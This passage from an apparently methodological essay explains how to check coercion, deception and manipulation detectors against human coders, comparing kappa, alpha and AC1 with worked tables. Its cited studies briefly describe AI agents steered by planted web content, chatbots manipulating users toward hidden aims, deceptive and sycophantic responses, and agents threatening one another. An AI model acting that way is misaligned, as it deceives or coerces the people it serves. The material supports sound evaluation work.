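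The maximum also becomes less reliable as texts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one in a thousand chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless 20-token message would set off a false alarm 2% of the time, and a harmless 1,000-token conversation 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real token scores are not independent, so the figures will differ, but a threshold chosen on short messages may be far too low for long ones.

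The last token can work well, because its activations may carry information about everything before it. But this depends on how researchers trained the detector. If they trained it to recognise threatening words as they occur, it is unlikely to respond to an exclamation mark after "weekend". In chat data, the last token may be a marker that closes the turn rather than part of the message.

The best rule for combining token scores into a message score depends on what the coders were asked. If they were asked whether there is a threat anywhere in the message, the maximum fits, as does a rule that requires several high-scoring tokens. The mean fits better if they were asked how much of the message is threatening, which they could answer by marking the threatening words. Researchers should choose the rule and the threshold using data other than the test messages. If they try all three rules on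 the test messages and report the best, some of the agreement will be luck.

### Training the coders

Lombard and colleagues recommend starting with an informal check on a few units, ideally from outside the material to be coded. Once the rules seem to work, the coders do a formal pilot test on a representative sample, and 30 units is a good rule of thumb. If agreement is too low, the researchers train the coders further or revise the instructions. They should replace a coder only in extreme cases. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that a reliability check is mainly a test of the written protocol, not of the people using it.

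Agreement between coders doesn't always improve steadily during training. Na and colleagues trained two coders in four rounds of 10 dialogues each, 461 utterances in all. After each round, the coders met to discuss their disagreements and update the codebook. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training round | Kappa |
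|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.67 |

Agreement fell in the second round, after the researchers had introduced a simplified evaluation protocol. Each round had only about 115 utterances, which by a rough calculation puts the margin of error on each kappa at about 0.13 in either direction, so the fall could easily be chance rather than an effect of the protocol. The rise in the third round is harder to explain by chance. Stopping after the first round would have left the researchers with a much less reliable codebook, and after the second they might have given up on the concept.

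The later improvement may have come from a clearer codebook, or the coders may have learned each other's habits in the meetings and settled on shared interpretations that they never wrote down. Krippendorff warns that thorough but undocumented training, discussion of how to read the instructions and settling doubts by consensus all produce "deceptively higher" agreement, which no longer indicates that others could reproduce the codes. To find out which explanation is right, the researchers could give the final codebook to two coders who had not attended the meetings. If the new pair reached a kappa near 0.67, the improvement would be due to the written rules.

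### Fresh units and independent coders

Agreement in training is a poor guide to how well the codebook will work on new material, because the team has revised it to fit the training texts. If the coders argue about Marco's message, write a rule for it and then code it again, they will agree, but they may still disagree about the next quoted threat. Machine-learning researchers hold back test data for the same reason. Lombard and colleagues therefore recommend a second formal test on a representative sample of the full material. The sample should have at least 50 units or 10% of the total, and rarely needs more than 300. For a set of 2,000 messages, 200 would be enough, although a rare concept might appear only once or twice in a random sample that size.

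They allow researchers to include the pilot units in this final sample if agreement in the pilot was adequate. That seems too lenient, because counting only the pilots that went well pushes up the final agreement figure.

The coders must work alone, and researchers must calculate agreement from the codes recorded before any discussion. Coders who have talked through every difference will agree even if the codebook is poor. Lombard and colleagues reviewed 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998. Of the 137 that reported on reliability, 15 stated that coders had discussed specific units while coding the reliability sample, and 86% didn't state how much training the coders had received.

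They also advise researchers not to serve as coders if they can avoid it, because this weakens the case that other people could apply the rules. Yet two of the three did all the coding for their own review. In *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability* (2004), Lombard and his co-authors defended the result partly by saying they knew their data had not come from coders who fell asleep or agreed on answers in advance. That may well be true, but readers have to take their word for it. The problem is worse for people who build a detector, because they have a stake in the outcome and, after months of looking at its output, know what it tends to flag. They can still be useful as coders alongside outsiders, if agreement among the outsiders is used to show whether other people reach the same codes.

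The other coders should be people another team could also recruit. Smith, Guo and colleagues recruited 247 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and told them they needn't be experts. Another team could easily do the same. Na and colleagues used two coders with expertise in both psychology and language technology, who may understand defences better but are harder to replace. Ordinary readers with proper training seem enough to code coercion in everyday messages, but threats that depend on knowledge of a particular trade may need specialists.

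### Keeping the detector's score out of sight

A coder who sees a score of 0.93 next to the invoice message may call it coercion because of the score rather than the codebook, and that code would not be an independent check on the detector. Hiding the score is not enough if the detector flagged every message in the batch, because coders would soon expect to find coercion. Researchers should therefore mix flagged and unflagged messages in random order and not tell coders how the messages were chosen.

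The annotation in *Inter-Agent Influence* had a blind part and an open part. In the blind part, annotators saw only the conversation and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent had expressed a threat. In the open part, they saw statements that the LLM judge had flagged, each with its label, and said whether the label was correct. The open part is quicker and helps to find false alarms, but seeing the label may sway annotators. It also can't show how many threats the judge missed, because annotators saw only what the judge had flagged, so only the blind codes are suitable for measuring a detector's recall.

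In Na and colleagues' study, two trained coders independently labelled all 2,336 utterances with a language-model system's recommendations already on the screen, and reached a kappa of 0.64. In a separate comparison, the suggestions cut the average time per task by 22%. But coders who work independently can still agree because both accepted the same suggestion. The study doesn't show how often that happened, so 0.64 may overstate how well the coders would have agreed unaided.

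### Settling the disagreements

After the reliability test, the researchers still need a single label for each message the coders disagreed on. Lombard and colleagues list several options: pick one coder's decision at random, take a majority vote, let an expert break the tie, or have the coders discuss the case until they agree. Whoever decides should still not know the detector's score. Discussion produces reasons that can improve the next version of the codebook, but the more confident coder may win the argument.

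The final labels can look more certain than they are, because a message the two coders argued about gets the same yes or no as one they agreed on at once. Researchers should keep the original codes and report the detector's results on disputed messages separately. If the detector is wrong mainly on those messages, the codebook may be at fault. Dropping them from the comparison would remove the hardest cases and make the detector look better than it is.

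## Which statistic measures agreement?

Researchers need a statistic to measure how well labels for the same messages match, first when they compare coders with one another to test the codebook, and again when they compare the detector with the final human labels. The common statistics usually give similar values when about half the messages contain the concept, but when the concept is rare, one statistic can make a detector look excellent while another makes it look close to useless.

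### One detector, two sets of messages

Suppose a coercion detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the human codes are perfect. The detector checks two sets of 2,000 messages, a balanced set in which half are coercive and a rare set in which only 1% are.

| | Balanced set: coercive | Balanced set: harmless | Rare set: coercive | Rare set: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 900 | 50 | 18 | 99 |
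| Detector does not flag | 100 | 950 | 2 | 1,881 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,980 |

Percent agreement is the share of messages that the detector and the human coders label the same way. It is (900 + 950) / 2,000 = 92.5% in the balanced set and (18 + 1,881) / 2,000 = 94.95% in the rare set.

Like accuracy, percent agreement makes no allowance for chance, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 99% on the rare set. The same problem arises when a concept is nearly always present. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to code spoken conversations between people and a chatbot. The judge agreed with their hand coding 92.1% of the time, averaged over several codes. One code was sycophancy, which appeared in almost every conversation, so a judge that labelled every conversation sycophantic would have scored well on it.

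### Correcting for chance

Most agreement coefficients compare the observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ:

coefficient = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate Aₑ. In the table below, c is the share of messages that the coder calls coercive, d is the share that the detector flags, and m is the average of c and d.

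| Statistic | Agreement expected by chance | Assumption about chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | cd + (1 − c)(1 − d) | Each side labels at random, at its own rate. |
| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² | Both sides label at random, at one shared rate. |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) | Raters guess only on hard cases, and each guess is fifty-fifty. |
| PABAK | 0.5 | Each side tosses a fair coin for every message. |

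PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. With two categories it equals 2A − 1, so it is just percent agreement on a different scale.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here the share of messages on which the two codes differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the probability that two codes drawn at random from all the codes, without replacement, differ. For two complete sets of yes-or-no codes, it is 2m(1 − m) × N / (N − 1), where N is the total number of codes. The last factor corrects for small samples. Without it, alpha would equal Scott's pi, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that the two converge as the number of codes grows. Alpha's practical advantage is that it also works with more than two coders, missing codes and graded scales.

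In the balanced set, the coder calls 50% of messages coercive and the detector flags 47.5%. Cohen's expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.525 = 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.925, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.85.

In the rare set, c is 20 / 2,000 = 0.01, d is 117 / 2,000 = 0.0585 and m is 0.03425. The calculations are:

- Kappa: Aₑ = 0.01 × 0.0585 + 0.99 × 0.9415 = 0.9327, so κ = (0.9495 − 0.9327) / (1 − 0.9327) = 0.25.
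- Alpha: Dₒ = 101 / 2,000 = 0.0505 and Dₑ = 2 × 0.03425 × 0.96575 × 4,000 / 3,999 = 0.0662, so α = 1 − 0.0505 / 0.0662 = 0.24.
- AC1: Aₑ = 2 × 0.03425 × 0.96575 = 0.0662, so AC1 = (0.9495 − 0.0662) / (1 − 0.0662) = 0.95.

| Statistic | Balanced set | Rare set |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92.5% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Scott's pi | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.24 |
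| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The detector is equally good at recognising coercion in both sets. Only the share of coercive messages has changed. If the human codes are perfect, kappa follows from that share (c), the recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

κ = 2c(1 − c)(R − F) / [c(1 − d) + d(1 − c)], where d = cR + (1 − c)F

This detector's kappa would be 0.74 if 10% of messages were coercive, but 0.03 if only 0.1% were. Kappa on a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of kappa in ordinary traffic.

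### The kappa paradox

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this behaviour in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. They saw it as a paradox because two raters could agree on almost everything and still get a low score. When nearly all cases fall into one category, expected agreement is already close to 1, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. In the rare set, Cohen's expected agreement is only 0.067 below 1, and the detector's errors account for 0.051 of that gap.

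They also described how raters can get a higher kappa by using a category at different rates. Suppose two coders agree on 60 of 100 messages, and each calls 50 of them coercive. Their kappa is 0.20. If two other coders also agree on 60, but one calls 70 messages coercive and the other calls 30, their kappa is 0.31, although they plainly differ on how common coercion is. Alpha is 0.20 for both pairs.

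Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, thinks kappa subtracts too much for chance agreement because its formula treats every label as a possible guess. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he argues that raters classify "textbook" cases with little or no error and guess only when a case is hard. AC1 is meant to remove only the cases on which raters agreed by guessing, and to give the share of the remaining cases on which they agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's expected chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, which is why AC1 doesn't drop sharply when most cases get the same label.

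Gwet's account of how people code is more realistic than Cohen's, but nobody records which labels were guesses, so AC1 has to estimate their share from how unevenly the labels are split between categories. With two categories, the estimate is 4m(1 − m). For the same detector and the same perfect codes, this gives an estimated share of guesses of 13% in the rare set and 99.9% in the balanced set. But a concept isn't necessarily easy to recognise because it is rare, and veiled threats, for example, would be no easier to recognise if they became less common.

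AC1 can also be high when the labels contain no information. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the material and said yes at random 20% of the time. A coefficient of the same type as Scott's pi stayed near zero, as it should, but AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36. The effect is much stronger in the rare set. If the detector flagged 117 messages at random, kappa would be zero, but AC1 would be expected to fall only from 0.95 to 0.93. If it flagged nothing, kappa would again be zero, but AC1 would rise to 0.99.

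Krippendorff defended alpha by arguing that reliability data must show whether coders can tell cases apart. If almost every message is harmless, coders' agreement on the harmless ones is weak evidence that they would recognise a threat. He therefore saw no paradox in a low coefficient, because data with so little variation can't show much reliability. On this view, the remedy is to find more coercive messages for the reliability test rather than change the formula. He also objected that kappa is higher when coders use a category at different rates. Alpha avoids this by pooling their codes, which treats the coders as interchangeable.

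Other critics reject chance correction altogether. Robert Pontius and Marco Millones, who compare maps with reference data, argued in *Death to Kappa* (2011) that random labelling is not a serious alternative to the method under test, so its expected accuracy is a poor baseline. They preferred to split disagreement into the part caused by using a category too often and the part caused by applying it to the wrong cases. In the rare set, the detector flags 117 messages although the set contains only 20 coercive ones, and this excess accounts for 97 of the 101 disagreements. The other four are two missed threats and two false alarms, which offset each other in the count. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than 0.25 because it suggests trying a higher threshold before changing the detector.

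I would use a different statistic for each comparison. For two coders, I would use alpha, because the coders are interchangeable and the aim is to find out whether their codes carry information about the messages. An alpha of zero means that they carry none.

 

For a detector measured against settled human labels, recall and precision describe its errors more directly, and kappa or alpha is a useful supplement.

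### Lopsided labels in recent studies

Several studies from 2026 show that an agreement coefficient may depend on very few cases. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of dialogues from Avalon, a game in which some players hide their allegiance. Two annotators and an LLM judge passed or failed 200 written analyses of who was lying. On one criterion, the annotators passed all 200 and the judge passed 199. Observed and expected agreement were both 0.995, so kappa was zero, while PABAK was 0.99. On another criterion, all three passed every analysis, so kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero). With at most one failure to find, the test could hardly show whether the raters would recognise a bad analysis, and neither result means that they were careless.

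*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, also reports a kappa of 0.000 where one annotator gave every case the same label, so it publishes percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. This avoids a misleadingly low kappa, but all three of these statistics can be high even when raters rarely agree on the uncommon label.

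Agreement statistics can differ widely when a label is rare. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) tested whether planted web content could steer the recommendations of AI agents. Two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, labelled 1,600 of the agents' explanations. Haiku labelled 1.9% of them as recognising an attempt at manipulation, and Gemini labelled 0.9%. For this label, the judges agreed 99.1% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.99 but a kappa of 0.66.

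These percentages imply that Haiku applied the label 30 times and Gemini 15 times, and that all of Gemini's cases were among Haiku's. Haiku's estimate of how often agents noticed the manipulation was therefore twice Gemini's, despite an AC1 of 0.99. The judges disagreed more on a label that marked partial acceptance of the planted claim. Agreement was 89.9% and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was only 0.25. Gemini applied this label to about a fifth of the roughly 160 explanations that Haiku applied it to.

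Pooling many labels can hide even more disagreement. In a small worked example by Menzner and Leidner, three annotators chose from 31 kinds of media bias and never used 20 of them. AC1 was 0.90 with all 31 labels included and 0.65 with only the 11 that someone had used, although no annotator had changed a decision. The pi-type coefficient was 0.23 both times. Coding coercion together with thirty concepts that never occur could raise a research team's pooled AC1 in the same way, so the team should report each concept separately.

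Labels such as "substantial" add to the confusion. A common scale by Landis and Koch calls a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters had a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885, so switching statistics would move them from substantial to almost perfect on the same decisions. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

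### Why AUROC and correlation don't measure agreement

The AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks messages. Suppose a detector scores every coercive message 0.04 and every harmless one 0.01. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and its kappa is zero. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement at the threshold people will use.

Correlation also fails to measure some kinds of disagreement. Suppose one coder rates the coerciveness of five messages as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and another rates the same messages as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the coders never give the same message the same rating. Alpha for numerical ratings is 0.40, because it counts the constant two-point gap as disagreement.

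In Davidson and colleagues' study, for example, the rates at which the two judges, Haiku and Gemini, applied the labels correlated at 0.98 across the eight agents. Yet Haiku found signs that an agent had resisted the manipulation in 10.6% of explanations, and Gemini in only 3.1%. Someone could use either judge to find out which labels were most common, but would get very different answers about how often agents resist.

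### Graded scores

Coders sometimes rate how coercive a message is instead of answering yes or no. Disagreement between a 3 and a 4 then matters less than disagreement between a 0 and a 4. Alpha accounts for this by weighting each disagreement. For numerical ratings the weight is the squared difference, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points as 16. Weighted kappa and AC2, an extension of AC1, also count small disagreements less than large ones.

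Lopsided ratings, like lopsided labels, can make alpha and kappa low even when annotators nearly always agree. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their ratings were within a point in 92% of cases, but alpha was −0.04. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for two annotators who gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. If nearly every item deserves a 9 or a 10, the differences between items are no larger than the differences between annotators. Such ratings may be adequate for establishing that the items are good, but not for ranking them.

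Before calculating alpha, researchers need to convert the detector's scores to the coders' scale, because a score of 0.8 is not necessarily equivalent to a rating of 8 out of 10. They can use separate data to work out the conversion and then calculate alpha on new messages. If the coders only answered yes or no, researchers can compare the score with the share of coders who said yes, provided enough people coded each message.

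It also matters whether the detector is compared with one coder or the average of several. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.57 for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, and an intraclass correlation of 0.80 for the panel's average. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the items. Averaging cancels some of the annotators' individual errors, so a detector may agree better with a panel's average than with any one of its members.

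### How certain is the coefficient?

A coefficient from a sample is an estimate, and for a rare concept it may depend on a handful of messages. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which imitates the effect of drawing a new sample:

1. Draw 2,000 messages at random from the 2,000 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it. Some messages will appear more than once and others not at all.
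2. Keep each message's human and detector labels together, and recalculate the coefficient.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. These are the ends of a 95% interval.

If several messages come from the same conversation, researchers should resample whole conversations, since the messages are not independent. Menzner and Leidner make the general point that resampling must match the structure of the study. Resampling messages also leaves the coders fixed, so the confidence interval doesn't cover the uncertainty about how other coders would have labelled them. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two coders. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that a widely used formula for its variance, included in common statistics packages, is invalid for confidence intervals.

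Saad and colleagues used 2,000 resamples to estimate intervals for kappa. For one criterion, the kappa between an annotator and the judge was 0.66, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.94, which is compatible with anything from poor to excellent agreement. The annotator had failed five of the 200 analyses and the judge seven, with four in common, so the estimate depended on the eight analyses that at least one of them had failed.

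Bootstrapping can't make up for missing cases. Where the judge failed only one of 200 analyses, about 37% of resamples would leave that one out, and kappa would be undefined in all of them. Researchers should report how often this happens instead of silently dropping those resamples. A better solution is to collect more positive cases. If researchers do this by oversampling messages that are likely to be coercive, they must weight the results back to the original mix before reporting agreement for ordinary traffic.

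### What to report together

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before they see the results, because it is tempting to pick the most flattering one afterwards. For the rare set, a useful report would look like this:

| Item | Result, with 95% interval where relevant |
|---|---|
| Sample | 2,000 messages, drawn at random |
| Flagged and coercive | 18 |
| Flagged but harmless | 99 |
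| Coercive but not flagged | 2 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 1,881 |
| Prevalence | 1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| Recall | 90% (70% to 97%) |
| Precision | 15% (10% to 23%) |

The intervals use standard approximations, and a bootstrap should give similar ones for kappa. The interval for recall is wide because it is based on only 20 coercive messages. Precision is low mainly because coercion is rare in this set.

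The same report should include Krippendorff's alpha for the coders' agreement with one another, with a confidence interval, because the table treats their final labels as correct. The usual cut-offs for alpha, 0.80 and 0.667, apply to agreement among the coders, not to the detector's kappa. The table's four counts are the most important figures to report, because readers who prefer AC1 or a statistic without chance correction can calculate it from them.

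## How well do people agree on coercion, deception and manipulation?

The worked examples so far treated the final human labels as correct, but people often disagree about coercion, deception and manipulation. How often they disagree depends on the concept, who the coders are and exactly what they have to decide.

### Coercion

The least encouraging figures come from *Inter-Agent Influence*, in which Smith, Guo and colleagues had annotators read conversations between AI agents. Two people independently read 53 of the 300 transcripts. They agreed on whether an agent had expressed a threat in 77% of these, with a kappa of 0.39. Across all four yes-or-no questions about each conversation, kappa was 0.27. Annotators also checked individual statements that the LLM judge had labelled coercive. Two annotators agreed on 77% of these statements, with a kappa of 0.29.

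These figures are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 0.39 is about 0.3, and the 0.29 comes from only 39 statements, so its true value could be zero. The pairs also changed between transcripts, so the results describe typical online recruits who had written guidance but no practice rounds.

Annotators agreed with the LLM judge more often than with each other. On the yes-or-no questions, agreement was 75% with the judge and 68% between annotators (kappas of 0.45 and 0.27). On the coercive statements, it was 83% and 77%. One possible reason is that seeing the judge's labels swayed them, an effect called anchoring. It can't explain much of the gap on the yes-or-no questions, which belonged to the blind part of the annotation. (Some annotators rated more than one transcript, so they may have learned the judge's habits from an earlier one.)

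Anchoring could explain the gap on the coercive statements, which belonged to the open part, but the persuasion results suggest its effect was small. Annotators confirmed 77% of the conversations the judge had flagged for persuasion without seeing its answer, and they accepted 76% of the labelled persuasive statements. This is only weak evidence because the two tasks differ. A better test would attach wrong labels to randomly chosen statements and count how often annotators accept those labels.

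### Manipulation

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied chatbots that gave everyday advice, some of which pursued an aim hidden from the user, such as steering a purchase. Two trained annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5. On how manipulative the chatbot was, they gave the same rating in only 6 conversations (alpha 0.61). On how far it pursued a hidden incentive, they gave the same rating in 13 (alpha 0.80). The final ratings on both questions separated the manipulative chatbots from the others almost perfectly, so the annotators seem to have differed mainly over degree. They agreed less on which tactic was used in each of 98 turns (alpha 0.47).

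People can also use the same scale in very different ways. In *CogManip* (2026), a collection of 1,680 dialogues, some annotators gave manipulation scores from 0 to 120, while an AI judge mostly stayed between 20 and 40. *CogManip* rescaled each annotator's scores to the same average and spread, and found a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's scores. Rescaling corrects for harsh and lenient annotators, but it also removes any real differences between the sets of dialogues they scored. That correlation means one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the judge is reliable.

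Agreement tends to be higher when coders look for specific acts. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (Wen, Ogot and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors answered 11 questions about each of 228 fraud reports, mostly written by victims. Kappa averaged 0.68. It was 0.88 for whether the fraudster claimed to represent an organisation, and 0.68 for threats of arrest, legal action or penalties, the question closest to coercion. The lowest values were 0.48 for building rapport and 0.49 for giving the victim something to make them feel obliged. Both tactics had fewer than 30 positive cases, which makes kappa unstable.

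### Deception

Coders agree best about deception when they can see what the model knew. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 100 responses to software tasks. In half the tasks, the user demanded something impossible, and the researchers checked whether the model recognised this in its written reasoning but promised it anyway. They agreed on 92% of these responses. In the other half, the user openly asked for help misleading someone, so the researchers only had to decide whether the model had helped. They agreed on 90%. The paper doesn't report a kappa. With two labels, 90% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.80 if half the responses were deceptive, but 0.44 if nine in ten were.

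In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in AI deception labelled 600 responses from the model DeepSeek-R1, with a kappa of 0.84 for the responses and 0.87 for the reasoning behind them. In games, coders can also check statements against a log of what happened. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified how honestly the better-informed agent behaved in 24 runs of a game, with an alpha of 0.71. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 for lies told by AI agents playing impostors.

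The recruits in *Inter-Agent Influence* did far worse, although they could open the source documents. They checked whether statements that the LLM judge had labelled false were false. Two annotators agreed on 77% of 108 statements, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.01. Most annotators accepted most of the labels, and the rejections of any two annotators overlapped no more than chance would predict.

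### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is closely related to manipulation and deception. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three conditions: the user expresses a view, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less sound. Three annotators applied this test to 48 invented conversations. Agreement (alpha) was 0.46 for the first condition, 0.64 for the second, 0.72 for the third and 0.67 for the final label.

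Coders agreed least on the simplest question, whether the user had expressed a view. The final label can be more reliable than the answers to one question because a single "no" rules out sycophancy, so coders who disagree on one question will still agree on the label if they both answer "no" to another. Splitting coercion into smaller questions, as suggested earlier, may also leave some that coders find hard.

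*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine rules for chatbots on 20 responses each, with two annotators per response. Kappa was 0.57 for deferring to the user, 0.76 for flattery and 0.90 for tactics that prolong the conversation. With so few responses, one more disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.1.

| Concept and question | Coders | Sample | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
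| Coercion: did an agent express a threat? | Changing pairs of online recruits | 53 transcripts | 77%, κ = 0.39 | Smith, Guo and colleagues |
| Coercion: is this statement coercive, as labelled? | Changing pairs of online recruits | 39 statements | 77%, κ = 0.29 | Smith, Guo and colleagues |
| Manipulation: how manipulative is the chatbot? | Two trained annotators | 17 conversations | α = 0.61 | Shen and colleagues |
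| Manipulation: which of 11 tactics did a fraudster use? | Two authors | 228 reports | Average κ = 0.68 | Wen and colleagues |
| Deception: software tasks | Two researchers | 50 + 50 responses | 92% and 90% | Liu and colleagues |
| Deception: test scenarios | Two specialists | 600 responses | κ = 0.84 | *DECOR* |
| Deception: conduct in a game | Three annotators | 24 runs | α = 0.71 | *Four Bridges* |
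| Deception: impostors in a game | Human annotators, one of whom covered only 10 matches | 48 matches | κ = 0.79 | *Lies We Can See* |
| Sycophancy: three conditions | Three annotators, two of them authors | 48 invented conversations | α = 0.46, 0.64 and 0.72 | Li and colleagues |
| Sycophancy: deference and flattery | Pairs of annotators | 20 responses for each | κ = 0.57 and 0.76 | Huang and colleagues |

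The table can't be used to rank the concepts by difficulty, because specialists and researchers did much of the deception coding, while untrained recruits did the coercion coding. The kappa of 0.68 for threats in fraud reports suggests that trained coders with a concrete question can do much better than 0.39, although part of the difference may be that fraudsters make blunter threats than AI agents do.

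### Why do coders disagree?

A low kappa can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. If the codebook is vague, disagreements cluster on a few kinds of case, whoever is coding. In *Four Bridges*, they were concentrated on cases at the boundaries of the decision rule. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, one question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The LLM judge counted offers made at any point, as the question literally asked, while annotators independently counted only offers made before the other agent rejected the proposal. Researchers can test whether a rule is at fault by rewriting it and giving it to new coders with new cases. If the rule was at fault, agreement on that kind of case should rise.

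Carelessness produces scattered errors on easy cases, and often one person makes most of them. To detect it, researchers can mix in cases with obvious answers, have coders label some cases again a few weeks later, and compare each coder with the others. In an earlier trial by Huang and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same 30 responses. One agreed with the LLM judge on 90% and the other on 77%. The lower figure is a reason to check the second annotator's work, but that person may have read the rule in a different but defensible way.

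Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information coders need to decide. In one of Li and colleagues' conversations, a user asks a chatbot to agree that a paragraph is elegant, and it does so with some reservations. Coders can't tell whether the praise is deserved without seeing the paragraph, so the codebook lets them answer "indeterminate". Researchers can test whether missing context causes disagreement by giving the context to a random half of the coders and checking whether they agree with each other more than the other half do.

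Coders can also agree well when a text leaves out important context. Wen and colleagues counted a tactic only if the report contained evidence of it. Under this rule, their AI model found rapport-building in just 4.9% of romance scams, probably because victims hadn't mentioned it. Two coders could both answer "no" for such a report and be wrong about what the fraudster did.

Finally, informed people may understand the same words differently. In *CEI* (2026), three people interpreted each of 300 scenarios involving indirect speech, such as sarcasm and passive aggression. Their kappa was 0.21. All three agreed on 43 scenarios, two agreed on 163, and all three differed on 94, so two readers of the same scenario agreed only about a third of the time. The researchers expected this because indirect remarks have several valid readings. Veiled threats are also indirect, so some disagreement about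 coercion probably has the same cause.

To identify legitimate disagreement, researchers need to rule out other causes. Coders should have a clear rule and the full context, give the same answer when they label the message again, and be able to explain it. A coder who missed a sentence will usually change the label once someone points it out, but a real difference of opinion will remain after discussion. A split that follows coders' experience also suggests legitimate disagreement, as when managers and junior staff consistently disagree about whether "Finish the training by Friday or I'll have your account locked" is coercive.

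### The noise ceiling

Coders' mistakes limit how good a detector can look. Suppose half of the messages are coercive and each coder independently mislabels 10% of them.

- Two coders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.
- A perfect detector agrees with one coder whenever that coder is right, which is 90% of the time. Kappa is 0.80.
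- A majority of three coders is right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97% of the time. Against the majority label, a perfect detector would have a kappa of 0.94.

A detector can therefore reach a higher kappa against a coder than two coders reach with each other. Under these assumptions, its maximum kappa against one coder is the square root of the kappa between the two coders, here √0.64 = 0.80. Its maximum against a majority of coders is higher still. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that simulate patients with depression, mental health professionals agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.43 to 0.57, but automated methods reached 0.70 to 0.82 against the professionals' majority labels.

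Independent errors could also explain why annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence* agreed more with the LLM judge than with each other. If each annotator were right 80% of the time, two of them would agree on 68% of answers, as they did on the yes-or-no questions. A judge that was right 92% of the time would agree with one annotator on 75% of answers, which also matches the observed rate. When both annotators gave the same answer, this judge would agree with them 87% of the time, and the actual figure was 84%.

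For the question about threats, even a perfect detector might reach a kappa of only about 0.62 (the square root of 0.39) against one of these annotators. The LLM judge reached 0.53. However, the 0.39 is so uncertain that the maximum could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

All of this assumes that coders make their mistakes independently. They won't if, say, the codebook never mentions bluffs and every coder treats them as harmless. In the next table, each coder still mislabels 10% of messages, but the share of mistakes common to all coders varies.

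| | No errors shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coders agree | 82% (κ = 0.64) | 91% (κ = 0.81) | 100% (κ = 1.00) |
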